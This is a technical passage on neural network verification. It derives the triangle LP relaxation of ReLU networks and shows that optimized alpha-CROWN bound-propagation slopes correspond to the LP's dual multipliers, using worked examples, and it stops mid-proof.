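# Optimized bound-propagation slopes and the dual of the LP relaxation in neural network verification

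## The verification problem, its linear relaxation and backward bound propagation

Neural network verification is the task of proving that the output of a trained neural network has a stated property for every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many points, so it can't be covered by testing inputs one at a time and requires a mathematical argument. Such proofs are needed partly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer, and partly because networks are used in safety-critical equipment. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and proved, for example, that a network always issues a clear-of-conflict advisory when the intruding aircraft is far enough away.

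Many verifiers compute a provable lower bound on the network's output. They can do this by solving a linear program (LP), an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear, or by passing linear bounds backward through the network, layer by layer. The backward method takes little more than matrix products, so it suits graphics processors. It leaves a slope free to choose at many of the neurons. When gradient ascent tunes these slopes, the method is called α-CROWN. According to LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, α-CROWN underlies the top two tools in the past two editions of VNN-COMP, the field's competition. The slopes encode the multipliers of the LP, and this link determines how much a verifier can gain by tuning the slopes.

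### The problem and why it is hard

A feedforward network alternates linear layers with a simple nonlinear function. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, write layer i as

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾,  ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ⁱ⁾),

where W⁽ⁱ⁾ is a matrix of weights, b⁽ⁱ⁾ a vector of biases, and the maximum acts on each entry separately. The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Its input z is the neuron's pre-activation and its output ẑ the post-activation. The network's input is x = ẑ⁽⁰⁾. The last layer, number L, has no ReLU and a single output, f(x) = z⁽ᴸ⁾.

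The input x ranges over a box C, the set of all points whose coordinates each differ from those of a reference point x₀ by at most ε. The verifier must show that f(x) > 0 for every x in C. A single output is enough for most purposes, because the last layer can compute any linear function of the network's original outputs. To show that an image classifier keeps its label, one takes f to be the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, and repeats the proof for each rival.

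The exact minimum f* = min f(x) over C would settle whether the property holds, but it is hard to find in general. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every instance. The difficulty comes from the kink in each ReLU. If the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is linear and the problem is an LP, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ sign patterns, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs.

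Approximation is also hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to the input. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of it within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. Their proof turns instances of set cover, an NP-hard problem, into networks.

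A verifier can settle for less than f*, however. Suppose it finds a number f̲ that is certainly no larger than f*. If f̲ is positive, then every input in the box has a positive output and the property holds. No one needs to know how far f̲ lies below the true minimum. The inference runs in one direction only, since a negative f̲ may mean that the property fails or merely that the bound is loose. What distinguishes a good bounding method is therefore how large a valid f̲ it finds, and how quickly. (LeCates and Wu add a practical caveat: tools calculate in floating-point arithmetic, so their guarantees hold only up to rounding.)

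Speed also matters because a verifier may have to compute many bounds. If the bound on the full problem is negative, the verifier can split the problem into subproblems and bound each one, a method called branch and bound. For instance, it can treat a ReLU's positive and negative cases separately. On one benchmark of small image classifiers, the verifier of Wang and colleagues processed about 208,000 branches per property on average, in about two minutes.

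### The triangle relaxation and the layerwise LP

Both routes to a lower bound start from intermediate bounds on the hidden neurons. For a neuron with pre-activation z, these are proven numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every x in C. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active and ẑ = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and ẑ = 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and ẑ is linear in z. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and all the difficulty of the problem comes from such neurons.

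For the first hidden layer the limits are exact and easy to compute. Neuron j has the value W⁽¹⁾ⱼx₀ + b⁽¹⁾ⱼ at the centre of the box, where W⁽¹⁾ⱼ is the j-th row of the matrix, and can vary in either direction by ε times the sum of the absolute weights in that row. For deeper layers, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, starts with interval arithmetic, which pushes ranges forward through the layers and is fast but gives loose limits. The usual alternative treats each hidden neuron as the output of a shorter network and bounds z and −z with the same method that later bounds f. Layers must be bounded in order from the input, because each layer's limits depend on those of the layers before it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that practical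 networks may require solving millions of these subproblems, which is why most verifiers use fast methods that give looser limits.

Given l and u, Ehlers replaces each unstable ReLU by three linear inequalities:

ẑ ≥ 0,  ẑ ≥ z,  ẑ ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Over the interval from l to u, the graph of the ReLU consists of two line segments that join (l, 0) to (0, 0) and (0, 0) to (u, u). The three inequalities describe the triangle with these three points as corners, which is the smallest convex set containing the graph. Its area is |l|u/2, so tighter intermediate bounds give a smaller triangle and a more accurate relaxation. The gap between the top edge and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l).

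Putting the pieces together gives the layerwise LP. It minimizes z⁽ᴸ⁾ subject to these constraints:

- x₀ − ε ≤ ẑ⁽⁰⁾ ≤ x₀ + ε, coordinate by coordinate;
- z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ for every layer i from 1 to L;
- ẑ = z for each neuron with l ≥ 0, and ẑ = 0 for each neuron with u ≤ 0;
- ẑ ≥ 0, ẑ ≥ z and ẑ ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for each neuron with l < 0 < u.

For an unstable neuron, the three inequalities imply l ≤ z ≤ u. This form of the LP does not separately bound z for stable neurons.

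Every run of the network satisfies all these constraints, so the LP minimizes the same output over a larger set, and its optimal value, p*, cannot exceed f*. A positive p* therefore proves that f* is positive. When p* is less than f*, it is because the LP allows combinations of values that no real input produces, with some ẑ strictly inside its triangle.

Linear programs are solvable in polynomial time, so the relaxation removes the exponential running time. It still requires considerable computation, because the LP has a variable for every activation in the network and a classifier needs one LP for each rival class of each image. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, judged this intractable with standard solvers and looked for a bound on the LP's optimal value that needs no solver.

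### Backward bound propagation

Backward bound propagation avoids the solver by using only one line per neuron at a time. Its standard example is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. For an unstable ReLU, CROWN keeps the top edge of the triangle as the upper bound and puts a single line through the origin underneath:

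αz ≤ ẑ ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

Any slope α in this range gives a valid lower bound, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

The procedure starts at the output, where f is already a linear function of the last hidden layer's post-activations: f = W⁽ᴸ⁾ẑ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁾. Let A⁽ⁱ⁾ stand for the row of coefficients on ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾, so that A⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᴸ⁾. The next task is to trade each ẑ for its z without ever overestimating f. The sign of the coefficient decides how. Where Aⱼ is nonnegative, a smaller ẑⱼ makes the sum smaller, so the lower line αⱼzⱼ is safe. Where Aⱼ is negative, a larger ẑⱼ makes the sum smaller, and the verifier must use the upper line. A diagonal matrix D⁽ⁱ⁾ collects the slopes of the chosen lines and a vector h⁽ⁱ⁾ their intercepts:

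| Neuron | Coefficient Aⱼ | Slope Dⱼⱼ | Intercept hⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always active (l ≥ 0) | any | 1 | 0 |
| Always inactive (u ≤ 0) | any | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable | Aⱼ ≥ 0 | αⱼ | 0 |
| Unstable | Aⱼ < 0 | u/(u − l) | −ul/(u − l) |

This gives A⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ ≥ A⁽ⁱ⁾(D⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾ + h⁽ⁱ⁾). The linear layer needs no approximation: substituting z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ turns the bound into a linear function of the layer before, with coefficients

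A⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ = A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾W⁽ⁱ⁾.

Repeating the two steps back to the input gives f(x) ≥ A⁽⁰⁾x + c for every x in the box, where c = b⁽ᴸ⁾ + Σ A⁽ⁱ⁾(D⁽ⁱ⁾b⁽ⁱ⁾ + h⁽ⁱ⁾) collects the constants and the sum runs over the hidden layers. The order matters because the entries of D⁽ⁱ⁾ depend on the signs in A⁽ⁱ⁾, which depend on the slopes in all later layers. Changing a slope near the output can therefore flip a sign nearer the input and switch a neuron there from one bounding line to the other.

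What remains is to minimize a linear function over a box, and for this there is a formula. Each coordinate of x moves by ε against the sign of its coefficient, which costs ε times the coefficient's absolute value. The final bound is

g(α) = A⁽⁰⁾x₀ − ε‖A⁽⁰⁾‖₁ + c,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and α now stands for all the slopes together. If the input set is a ball in some other ℓₚ norm, Hölder's inequality puts the dual norm ‖·‖_q in the same place, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the box p is infinite and q is 1. To bound f from above, the verifier runs the procedure on −f.

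A tiny network shows the steps with numbers. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input and two hidden ReLUs whose output always equals its input. Adding 1.2 to the output gives

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) + 1.2 = x + 1.2.

Let x range from −1 to 2, so that x₀ = 0.5 and ε = 1.5. The true minimum is 0.2, and the property f > 0 holds. The pre-activations are z₁ = x, with limits −1 and 2, and z₂ = −x, with limits −2 and 1. Both neurons are unstable. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the first neuron takes its lower line αz₁ and the second its upper line (z₂ + 2)/3. Substituting both gives

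f(x) ≥ αx − (2 − x)/3 + 1.2 = (α + 1/3)x + 8/15.

The coefficient of x is positive, so the minimum falls at x = −1 and g(α) = 0.2 − α. The method proves the property with slope 0 but not with any slope of 0.2 or more. The bound is valid for all these slopes, but it gets looser as the slope increases.

### Fixed rules for the slope

Early methods set the slopes by a formula instead of optimizing them. Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin algorithm gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, α = u/(u − l). Wong and Kolter derived the same value from the LP relaxation. They wrote the slope as a free variable that could be optimized, but fixed it in practice. Using equal slopes reduces computation because D no longer depends on the signs in A, so one series of matrix products works for every property and for both upper and lower bounds.

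Even this simple rule did well against the LP. Weng and colleagues compared the methods by certified radius, the largest ε for which the bound proves that the classifier keeps its answer. On their larger networks, their fast methods ran 33 to 14,000 times faster than LP-based methods and gave a radius within 35 percent of the LP-based one, usually within about 10 percent.

Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement of parallel lines. CROWN sets α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. The reason is geometric. Between l and u, the area between the ReLU and the line αz is

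½[(1 − α)u² + αl²],

which is linear in α and so takes its smallest value at one of the two ends, depending on which of u and |l| is larger. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the adaptive rule raised the certified radius by 26 percent over Fast-Lin. On a four-layer network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the gain was 19 to 21 percent. Computing time roughly doubled. For m layers of n neurons each, the cost including all the intermediate bounds grows as m²n³, and a network with more than 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one processor core.

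A smaller area at each neuron does not guarantee a better bound on f. In the tiny network, the first neuron has u = 2 and l = −1, so CROWN uses slope 1 and gets a bound of −0.8, while Fast-Lin uses 2/3 and gets −0.47. The best slope is 0, which leaves the largest area under the ReLU. The bound takes its minimum at x = −1, where any positive slope puts the lower line below the neuron's true value. The area rule doesn't account for where that minimum falls because it uses only one neuron's limits, while the best slope depends on the output weights and every other neuron. This is a reason to treat the slopes as variables and maximize g(α) directly, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did in *Fast and Complete*. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point and still return a proof if the value is positive.

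### Duality, and the question it raises

Linear programs have cheap lower bounds of their own, which come from weighting the constraints. Take the problem of minimizing x + 2y subject to x + y ≥ 3, y ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0:

- weight 1 on the first constraint and 0 on the second: x + 2y ≥ x + y ≥ 3, since y is positive;
- weight 1 on each: x + 2y = (x + y) + y ≥ 3 + 1 = 4.

The weights are the dual variables, or multipliers, of the LP. Weak duality is the property that any admissible set of multipliers gives a lower bound on the minimum. Finding the multipliers that give the largest lower bound is itself an LP, called the dual problem. Here the second choice is the best possible, because the point x = 2, y = 1 satisfies all the constraints and has the value 4. Strong duality is the theorem that every LP with a finite optimum has a set of multipliers whose bound equals that optimum. The layerwise LP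 has a finite optimum because any real run of the network satisfies its constraints and the input box keeps the objective finite. Salman and colleagues proved strong duality for a wider class of layerwise relaxations, in which the bounding functions need not be linear as long as their steepness is limited.

Multipliers and slopes thus behave alike. Any admissible choice of either gives a valid bound, a poor choice gives a loose one, and the interesting quantity is the best. One comparison between the two is immediate. The inequality ẑ ≥ αz is a weighted average of two edges of the triangle, α times ẑ ≥ z plus 1 − α times ẑ ≥ 0, and so the LP already contains every inequality that backward propagation uses. As long as both methods work with the same intermediate bounds, no choice of slopes can push g(α) above p*. (A verifier that re-optimizes the intermediate bounds as well is no longer under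 this ceiling.)

It is less obvious whether tuning the slopes can raise the bound to p*. The LP enforces both lower edges of every triangle and optimizes over all the neurons together, while backward propagation fixes a single line per neuron. Xu and colleagues note that earlier complete verifiers accepted the extra computation of an LP solver mainly because its bounds were much tighter than those of propagation with untuned slopes. In the tiny network, the right slope closes this gap, since g(0) and the LP value are both 0.2. How does the best slope-based bound, the maximum of g(α) over all slopes between 0 and 1, compare with the LP value in a network of any size?

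## How multipliers of the linear program become slopes

Comparing the two optima requires a translation between slopes and multipliers. For a single neuron it follows from the fact that ẑ ≥ αz is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower edges. If ẑ enters the output with a positive coefficient A, one can split A into nonnegative parts μ and γ, weight ẑ ≥ 0 by μ and ẑ ≥ z by γ, and add the two:

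Aẑ ≥ γz = αAz, where α = γ/(μ + γ).

Backward propagation with slope α uses this inequality. The weights μ and γ are multipliers of the LP, and α is the share of the coefficient assigned to the edge ẑ ≥ z. It remains to show that the same relation between multipliers and slopes holds layer by layer through a whole network.

### The Lagrangian of the layerwise LP

The standard tool for this is the Lagrangian, which is the objective plus, for each constraint, a multiplier times the amount by which a point violates it. Wang and colleagues move all terms to one side of each constraint and attach the multipliers as follows.

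| Constraint | Rewritten | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer i | z⁽ⁱ⁾ − W⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾ = 0 | ν⁽ⁱ⁾, of either sign |
| Lower edge ẑ ≥ 0 | −ẑ ≤ 0 | μ ≥ 0 |
| Lower edge ẑ ≥ z | z − ẑ ≤ 0 | γ ≥ 0 |
| Upper edge | (u − l)ẑ − uz + ul ≤ 0 | λ ≥ 0 |
| Input at most x₀ + ε | ẑ⁽⁰⁾ − x₀ − ε ≤ 0 | ξ⁺ ≥ 0 |
| Input at least x₀ − ε | x₀ − ε − ẑ⁽⁰⁾ ≤ 0 | ξ⁻ ≥ 0 |

The upper edge appears here multiplied through by u − l, which clears the fraction. Each unstable neuron has its own μ, γ and λ. Stable neurons need none of the three, because one can substitute ẑ = z or ẑ = 0 directly. The Lagrangian is then

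L = z⁽ᴸ⁾ + Σ ν⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀ(z⁽ⁱ⁾ − W⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾) + ξ⁺ᵀ(ẑ⁽⁰⁾ − x₀ − ε) + ξ⁻ᵀ(x₀ − ε − ẑ⁽⁰⁾) + Σ [−μẑ + γ(z − ẑ) + λ((u − l)ẑ − uz + ul)].

The first sum runs over the layers from 1 to L and the second over the unstable neurons, whose indices the formula omits. The superscript ᵀ denotes a transpose.

At a point that satisfies all the constraints, the equalities add nothing to L and the inequalities add zero or less, so L is at most the objective. Minimizing L over all values of z and ẑ, including those that violate the constraints, therefore gives a lower bound on p*, the optimal value of the LP. Because L is linear in these unrestricted variables, the minimum is finite, and the bound useful, only if the multipliers make every coefficient of z and ẑ zero. The bound is then the sum of the remaining constant terms, and the dual problem is to choose the multipliers that maximize it.

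### From zero coefficients to a backward pass

The cancellation conditions are easiest to solve starting from the output. The variable z⁽ᴸ⁾ has coefficient 1 in the objective and ν⁽ᴸ⁾ in the last linear layer, so ν⁽ᴸ⁾ = −1.

A hidden post-activation ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ appears in the next linear layer, where its coefficients are −W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ᵀν⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾. Write ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ for W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ᵀν⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾. For one unstable neuron in layer i, the two conditions are:

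- coefficient of ẑ: −ν̂ − μ − γ + (u − l)λ = 0, so ν̂ = (u − l)λ − (μ + γ);
- coefficient of z: ν + γ − uλ = 0, so ν = uλ − γ.

The layers after i have already determined ν̂. By the first condition it equals the weight on the upper edge, scaled by u − l, minus the total weight on the two lower edges. Assume for the moment that no neuron puts weight on the upper edge and on a lower edge at the same time. Then the sign of ν̂ decides which side gets the weight. With [ν̂]⁺ = max(ν̂, 0) and [ν̂]⁻ = max(−ν̂, 0),

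(u − l)λ = [ν̂]⁺ and μ + γ = [ν̂]⁻.

If ν̂ is positive, then μ and γ are zero, λ is ν̂/(u − l), and the second condition gives ν = uν̂/(u − l). If ν̂ is negative, then λ is zero and ν = −γ. Since μ + γ = −ν̂, writing γ = α(μ + γ) gives ν = αν̂. For an always-active neuron, z and ẑ are the same variable with total coefficient ν − ν̂, so ν = ν̂. An always-inactive neuron has ẑ = 0, which leaves only the coefficient ν on z, so ν = 0.

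In every case ν is ν̂ times a number, and the possible numbers are u/(u − l), α, 1 and 0. These are the slopes that backward propagation collects in the diagonal matrix D⁽ⁱ⁾. The multipliers therefore satisfy a recursion from the output to the input:

ν⁽ᴸ⁾ = −1,  ν̂⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀν⁽ⁱ⁾,  ν⁽ⁱ⁾ = D⁽ⁱ⁾ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾.

Bound propagation starts from A⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᴸ⁾ and continues with A⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ = A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾W⁽ⁱ⁾. This recursion is the same as the one for ν̂, up to sign. At the last hidden layer, ν̂⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = −W⁽ᴸ⁾ᵀ, which is −A⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ written as a column. Suppose ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ = −A⁽ⁱ⁾ at some layer. Then ν̂ is negative exactly where A is positive, so both procedures choose the same line at every neuron, and D⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same in both. The next step gives ν̂⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀD⁽ⁱ⁾ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾, which is −A⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾. By induction, ν̂ = −A at every layer back to the input, so the coefficients that a verifier carries backward are, up to sign, the multipliers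 of the linear layers.

The constants also agree. At the input, cancellation requires ξ⁺ − ξ⁻ = ν̂⁽⁰⁾, and the two box constraints leave the constant −ν̂⁽⁰⁾ᵀx₀ minus ε times the sum of all entries of ξ⁺ and ξ⁻. That sum is smallest when no coordinate has weight on both of its limits, and it then equals ‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁. Adding the remaining constants gives the dual objective

−Σ ν⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀb⁽ⁱ⁾ + Σ ulλ − ν̂⁽⁰⁾ᵀx₀ − ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁.

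Substituting −A for ν̂ turns this, term by term, into g(α), the bound from backward propagation. For example, the second sum becomes the sum of A times the intercept −ul/(u − l) over the neurons that use their upper line. The two agree for every choice of slopes, not only the best one.

It also gives a second proof that any slope between 0 and 1 is safe. Weak duality requires μ and γ to be nonnegative, but a slope above 1 would make μ negative and a slope below 0 would make γ negative.

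Each term ulλ is negative and is the amount by which the intercept of one neuron's upper line lowers the bound, so these terms help a branch-and-bound verifier decide which neuron to split. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to global robustness, the property that any two inputs within ε of each other have outputs within δ. Its LP contains two copies of the network and extra variables for the differences between corresponding neurons. A solver bounds each subproblem, but a single backward pass computes the multipliers used to rank the neurons. For an unstable neuron in either copy, the pass multiplies by u/(u − l) whatever the sign, which amounts to fixing α at u/(u − l). On 817 problems, the paper's tool solved more instances than the baselines, and more efficiently.

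### The dictionary

For an unstable neuron, the translation in both directions is:

| Direction | Formula |
|---|---|
| Multipliers to slope | α = γ/(μ + γ) |
| Slope to multiplier of ẑ ≥ z | γ = α[ν̂]⁻ |
| Slope to multiplier of ẑ ≥ 0 | μ = (1 − α)[ν̂]⁻ |
| Upper edge (no slope involved) | λ = [ν̂]⁺/(u − l) |

Each slope α is a ratio of two multipliers. Doubling the network's output weights and bias doubles μ, γ, λ and ν in every hidden layer but leaves each α unchanged. Recovering μ and γ from α also requires ν̂, which depends on the slopes in all later layers.

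This difference matters once a network has two hidden layers. Let x range from −1 to 1, and take z₁ = x, z₂ = ẑ₁ − ½ and f = ẑ₂. Both neurons are unstable. Backward propagation gives f ≥ α₂(α₁x − ½), and hence

g(α) = −α₁α₂ − α₂/2.

With multipliers γ₂ = α₂ and γ₁ = α₁α₂, the same bound is −γ₁ − γ₂/2, which is linear in the multipliers, as the dual objective of an LP must be. In terms of the slopes, the bound is −α₁α₂ − α₂/2, and the product α₁α₂ makes it neither concave nor convex. An LP solver and a slope optimizer can therefore search the same family of bounds in different coordinates, but the objective is simpler in the solver's coordinates.

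The ratio is undefined when μ and γ are both zero, which happens whenever ν̂ is zero or positive. If ν̂ is zero, the neuron's post-activation has no weight in the bound, and if ν̂ is positive, the neuron uses its upper line. Any slope works in both cases, and the reverse formulas return μ = γ = 0 for all of them, so many settings of the slopes can describe one set of multipliers. The gradient of g with respect to such a neuron's slope is also zero while ν̂ stays positive. The slope starts to affect g only if a change in a later layer makes ν̂ negative.

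The upper line involves no free choice, because the triangle has only one upper edge and ν̂ fixes the weight on it. The formula for λ divides by u − l only because of how the constraint was written. If the fraction had been left in the constraint, the multiplier would be [ν̂]⁺.

The derivation assumed that no neuron has positive multipliers on both its upper edge and a lower edge, but the dual of the LP allows this. Raising λ by t and μ + γ by (u − l)t leaves ν̂ unchanged and lowers the bound by −ult, a positive amount. In return, ν can shift by anything between lt and ut, depending on how the increase is divided between μ and γ. This has the same effect as a multiplier on z ≥ l or z ≤ u, two limits that the triangle implies. Salman and colleagues include these limits explicitly in their dual and accordingly describe the backward rule as a suboptimal choice for unstable neurons. The extra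 freedom can raise the best bound only if some l or u is tighter than the relaxation of the earlier layers implies, so whether the two optimal values are equal depends on where the intermediate bounds come from.

### A worked example

Consider

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − x on the interval from −1 to 3.

This function is the absolute value of x, so its true minimum is 0. To write it in layers, let the first neuron have z₁ = x and the second z₂ = x + 1, with output f = 2ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ + 1. The input interval has centre x₀ = 1 and radius ε = 2, so z₂ ranges from 0 to 4. The second neuron is therefore always active and only carries x forward.

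The backward pass starts from ν⁽²⁾ = −1. Multiplying by the output weights 2 and −1 gives ν̂₁ = −2 and ν̂₂ = 1. The first neuron is unstable with l = −1 and u = 3. Since ν̂₁ is negative, λ = 0 and μ + γ = 2, and the only decision left is how to divide the 2. With γ = 2α, the pass continues with ν₁ = −2α for the first neuron and ν₂ = 1 for the second. At the input, ν̂⁽⁰⁾ = 1 − 2α. The bias terms cancel, leaving

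g(α) = (2α − 1) − 2|2α − 1|.

The same bound follows by hand from replacing max(0, x) with αx, which gives f(x) ≥ (2α − 1)x.

| Slope α | γ | μ | Linear lower bound on f | Its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −x | −3 |
| 1 (CROWN's rule, as u ≥ −l) | 2 | 0 | x | −1 |
| 3/4 (Fast-Lin's rule, u/(u − l)) | 3/2 | 1/2 | x/2 | −1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The LP value is 0. Adding the constraints ẑ₁ ≥ 0 and ẑ₁ ≥ x, each with weight 1, gives 2ẑ₁ − x ≥ 0, and the point x = 0, ẑ₁ = 0 attains this bound. The optimal multipliers are therefore μ = γ = 1, which correspond to the slope α = 1/2. Neither of the two fixed rules produces this slope. CROWN's rule cannot produce it for any unstable neuron because it only allows slopes of 0 and 1.

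The best slope here is strictly between 0 and 1 because the LP's solution lies at z = 0, the kink of the ReLU. Complementary slackness means that, in an optimal solution, a constraint can have a positive multiplier only if it holds with equality. The edges ẑ ≥ 0 and ẑ ≥ z both hold with equality only at z = 0. If z were negative at the solution, only ẑ ≥ 0 would hold with equality and the multipliers would give slope 0, while a positive z would give slope 1. The earlier network with output x + 1.2 has its solution at a negative z, so its best slope is 0.

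That earlier network also has a neuron on its upper line. This is the second neuron, with l = −2, u = 1 and ν̂ = 1, so λ = 1/3. It has no slope to tune, and its term ulλ lowers the bound by 2/3.

### Who established the correspondence

The dual view of the LP came from Wong and Kolter, who used it to train classifiers that are guaranteed to be robust even against an attacker who knows the whole network. They wrote the dual as another network that runs backward from the output to the input, with α as a free parameter. They then fixed α, which left nothing to optimize but prevents the bound from reaching the LP's value in cases like the example above.

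Salman and colleagues connected this dual network to bound propagation. For any activation function bounded by one line above and one below, their derivation produces a backward recursion that uses the slopes of those lines. With the lower line αz, the recursion reproduces the formula of Wong and Kolter. Fast-Lin and CROWN are special cases, each with its own rule for α. They also note that DeepZ and DeepPoly, which come from a separate line of work, give the same bounds as Fast-Lin and CROWN respectively. These methods differ mainly in the slope, although their inventors described them in quite different terms.

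This result concerns slopes that someone has already chosen. If each neuron has a single lower line αz, then α is part of the problem's data and the line has one multiplier. The slope becomes a quantity that the dual can determine only when the LP contains both lower edges, each with a multiplier of its own. Xu and colleagues passed over this distinction when they credited the earlier work with showing that α is "equivalent to dual variables". Taken literally the phrase is wrong, since α is a ratio and says nothing about the size of μ or γ. They did draw the consequence that made the correspondence useful, namely that an optimal α can give the same bound as the LP when both use the same intermediate bounds. They stated this in a sentence, without a proof. (Their formula for the optimized lower bound also prints a minimum over α where it needs a maximum.)

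Wang and colleagues gave the explicit conversions for a larger LP that also has multipliers for the constraints added by branch and bound. Setting those extra multipliers to zero gives the case derived here. Their appendix contains the Lagrangian, the induction that identifies ν̂ with −A, and the formulas for μ and γ in terms of α. One passage there matches ν⁽ⁱ⁾ with −A⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾D⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾, although their definitions give −A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾. To prove that optimal slopes reach the LP value, they take an optimal dual solution from an LP solver, set each slope to γ/(μ + γ), and run the backward pass with those slopes. Salman and colleagues use different notation, writing λ for ν̂ and μ for ν, so their μ is not the multiplier of ẑ ≥ 0.

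## Why the best slopes reach the value of the linear program

With the intermediate bounds held fixed, the best slopes give exactly the LP value, provided one condition holds. For every unstable neuron, the LP's constraints on the input and on the earlier layers must already force l ≤ z ≤ u. Then

max g(α) = p*,

where the maximum runs over all slopes between 0 and 1.

The condition holds when l and u come from a method that bounds z over the same relaxed earlier layers. Interval arithmetic, backward propagation and a separate LP for each neuron all do this, since none of them returns an l above the smallest z those layers allow or a u below the largest. The condition can fail when a verifier takes l and u from a stronger method, such as an exact solver. Stable neurons don't affect the condition because the LP puts no limits on their z.

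Since g(α) can never exceed p*, a proof only has to exhibit slopes that attain it.

### Slopes from an optimal dual solution

Wang and colleagues obtain the equality as a corollary of the correspondence between slopes and multipliers. Any slopes α give admissible multipliers with dual objective g(α), so g(α) ≤ d*, where d* is the optimal value of the dual problem. For the reverse inequality, we start from an optimal dual solution and set α = γ/(μ + γ) at each unstable neuron, or any value if μ and γ are both zero. If no neuron has nonzero multipliers on both its upper edge and a lower edge, these slopes determine all the other multipliers through the backward recursion. The backward pass then reproduces the optimal solution, so g(α) = d*. Strong duality for linear programs gives d* = p*.

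The published corollary covers the larger LP used in branch and bound, which adds constraints such as z ≥ 0. The earlier layers usually don't imply such a constraint, and no slope can express it, so Wang and colleagues give each one its own multiplier β ≥ 0. Maximizing the bound over α and β together then gives the value of the larger LP.

Their formula for the dual objective assumes that no neuron has positive weight on both its upper edge and a lower edge, but their proof does not mention this requirement. By complementary slackness, a neuron can have positive weight on both edges in an optimal dual solution only if both hold with equality at every optimal point of the LP. These edges meet only at the corners (l, 0) and (u, u) of the triangle. So if some optimal point has every unstable neuron's z strictly between its l and u, every optimal dual solution meets the requirement and the proof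 is complete.

Optimal points at the corners are common, however, because the limits of the first hidden layer are exact. In the earlier network with output x + 1.2, the LP's solution is at x = −1, which puts one neuron at its lower limit and the other at its upper limit. There the first neuron can have λ = t, μ = 1 + 3t and γ = 0 for any t from 0 to 1/6, and the dual objective is 0.2 for every such t. Only t = 0 corresponds to a backward pass. An LP solver could return any of these solutions, so the proof requires that at least one optimal solution has no such overlap. A direct argument that doesn't use multipliers proves this.

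### A proof one layer at a time

We start at the last hidden layer, where the LP minimizes Aẑ + b⁽ᴸ⁾ with A = W⁽ᴸ⁾. If the pre-activations z of that layer are fixed, each unstable ẑⱼ can still range from max(0, zⱼ) to the upper edge of its triangle. When Aⱼ is negative, the best choice is the upper edge, which is linear in zⱼ. When Aⱼ is nonnegative, the best choice is max(0, zⱼ), which contributes Aⱼ·max(0, zⱼ) to the objective.

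The remaining step is to minimize over z. Let Z be the set of vectors z that the constraints on the input and the earlier layers allow. The vertical segment exists only when l ≤ zⱼ ≤ u, so in general z must lie in Z and also satisfy these limits. The proof uses the assumption about the intermediate bounds here. If the constraints that define Z already imply the limits, the minimization runs over all of Z.

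The ReLU itself is a maximum over slopes:

max(0, z) = max { αz : 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 }.

A positive z selects α = 1 and a negative z selects α = 0. Substituting this at every neuron with Aⱼ ≥ 0 gives

p* = min over z in Z of max over α of φ(z, α),

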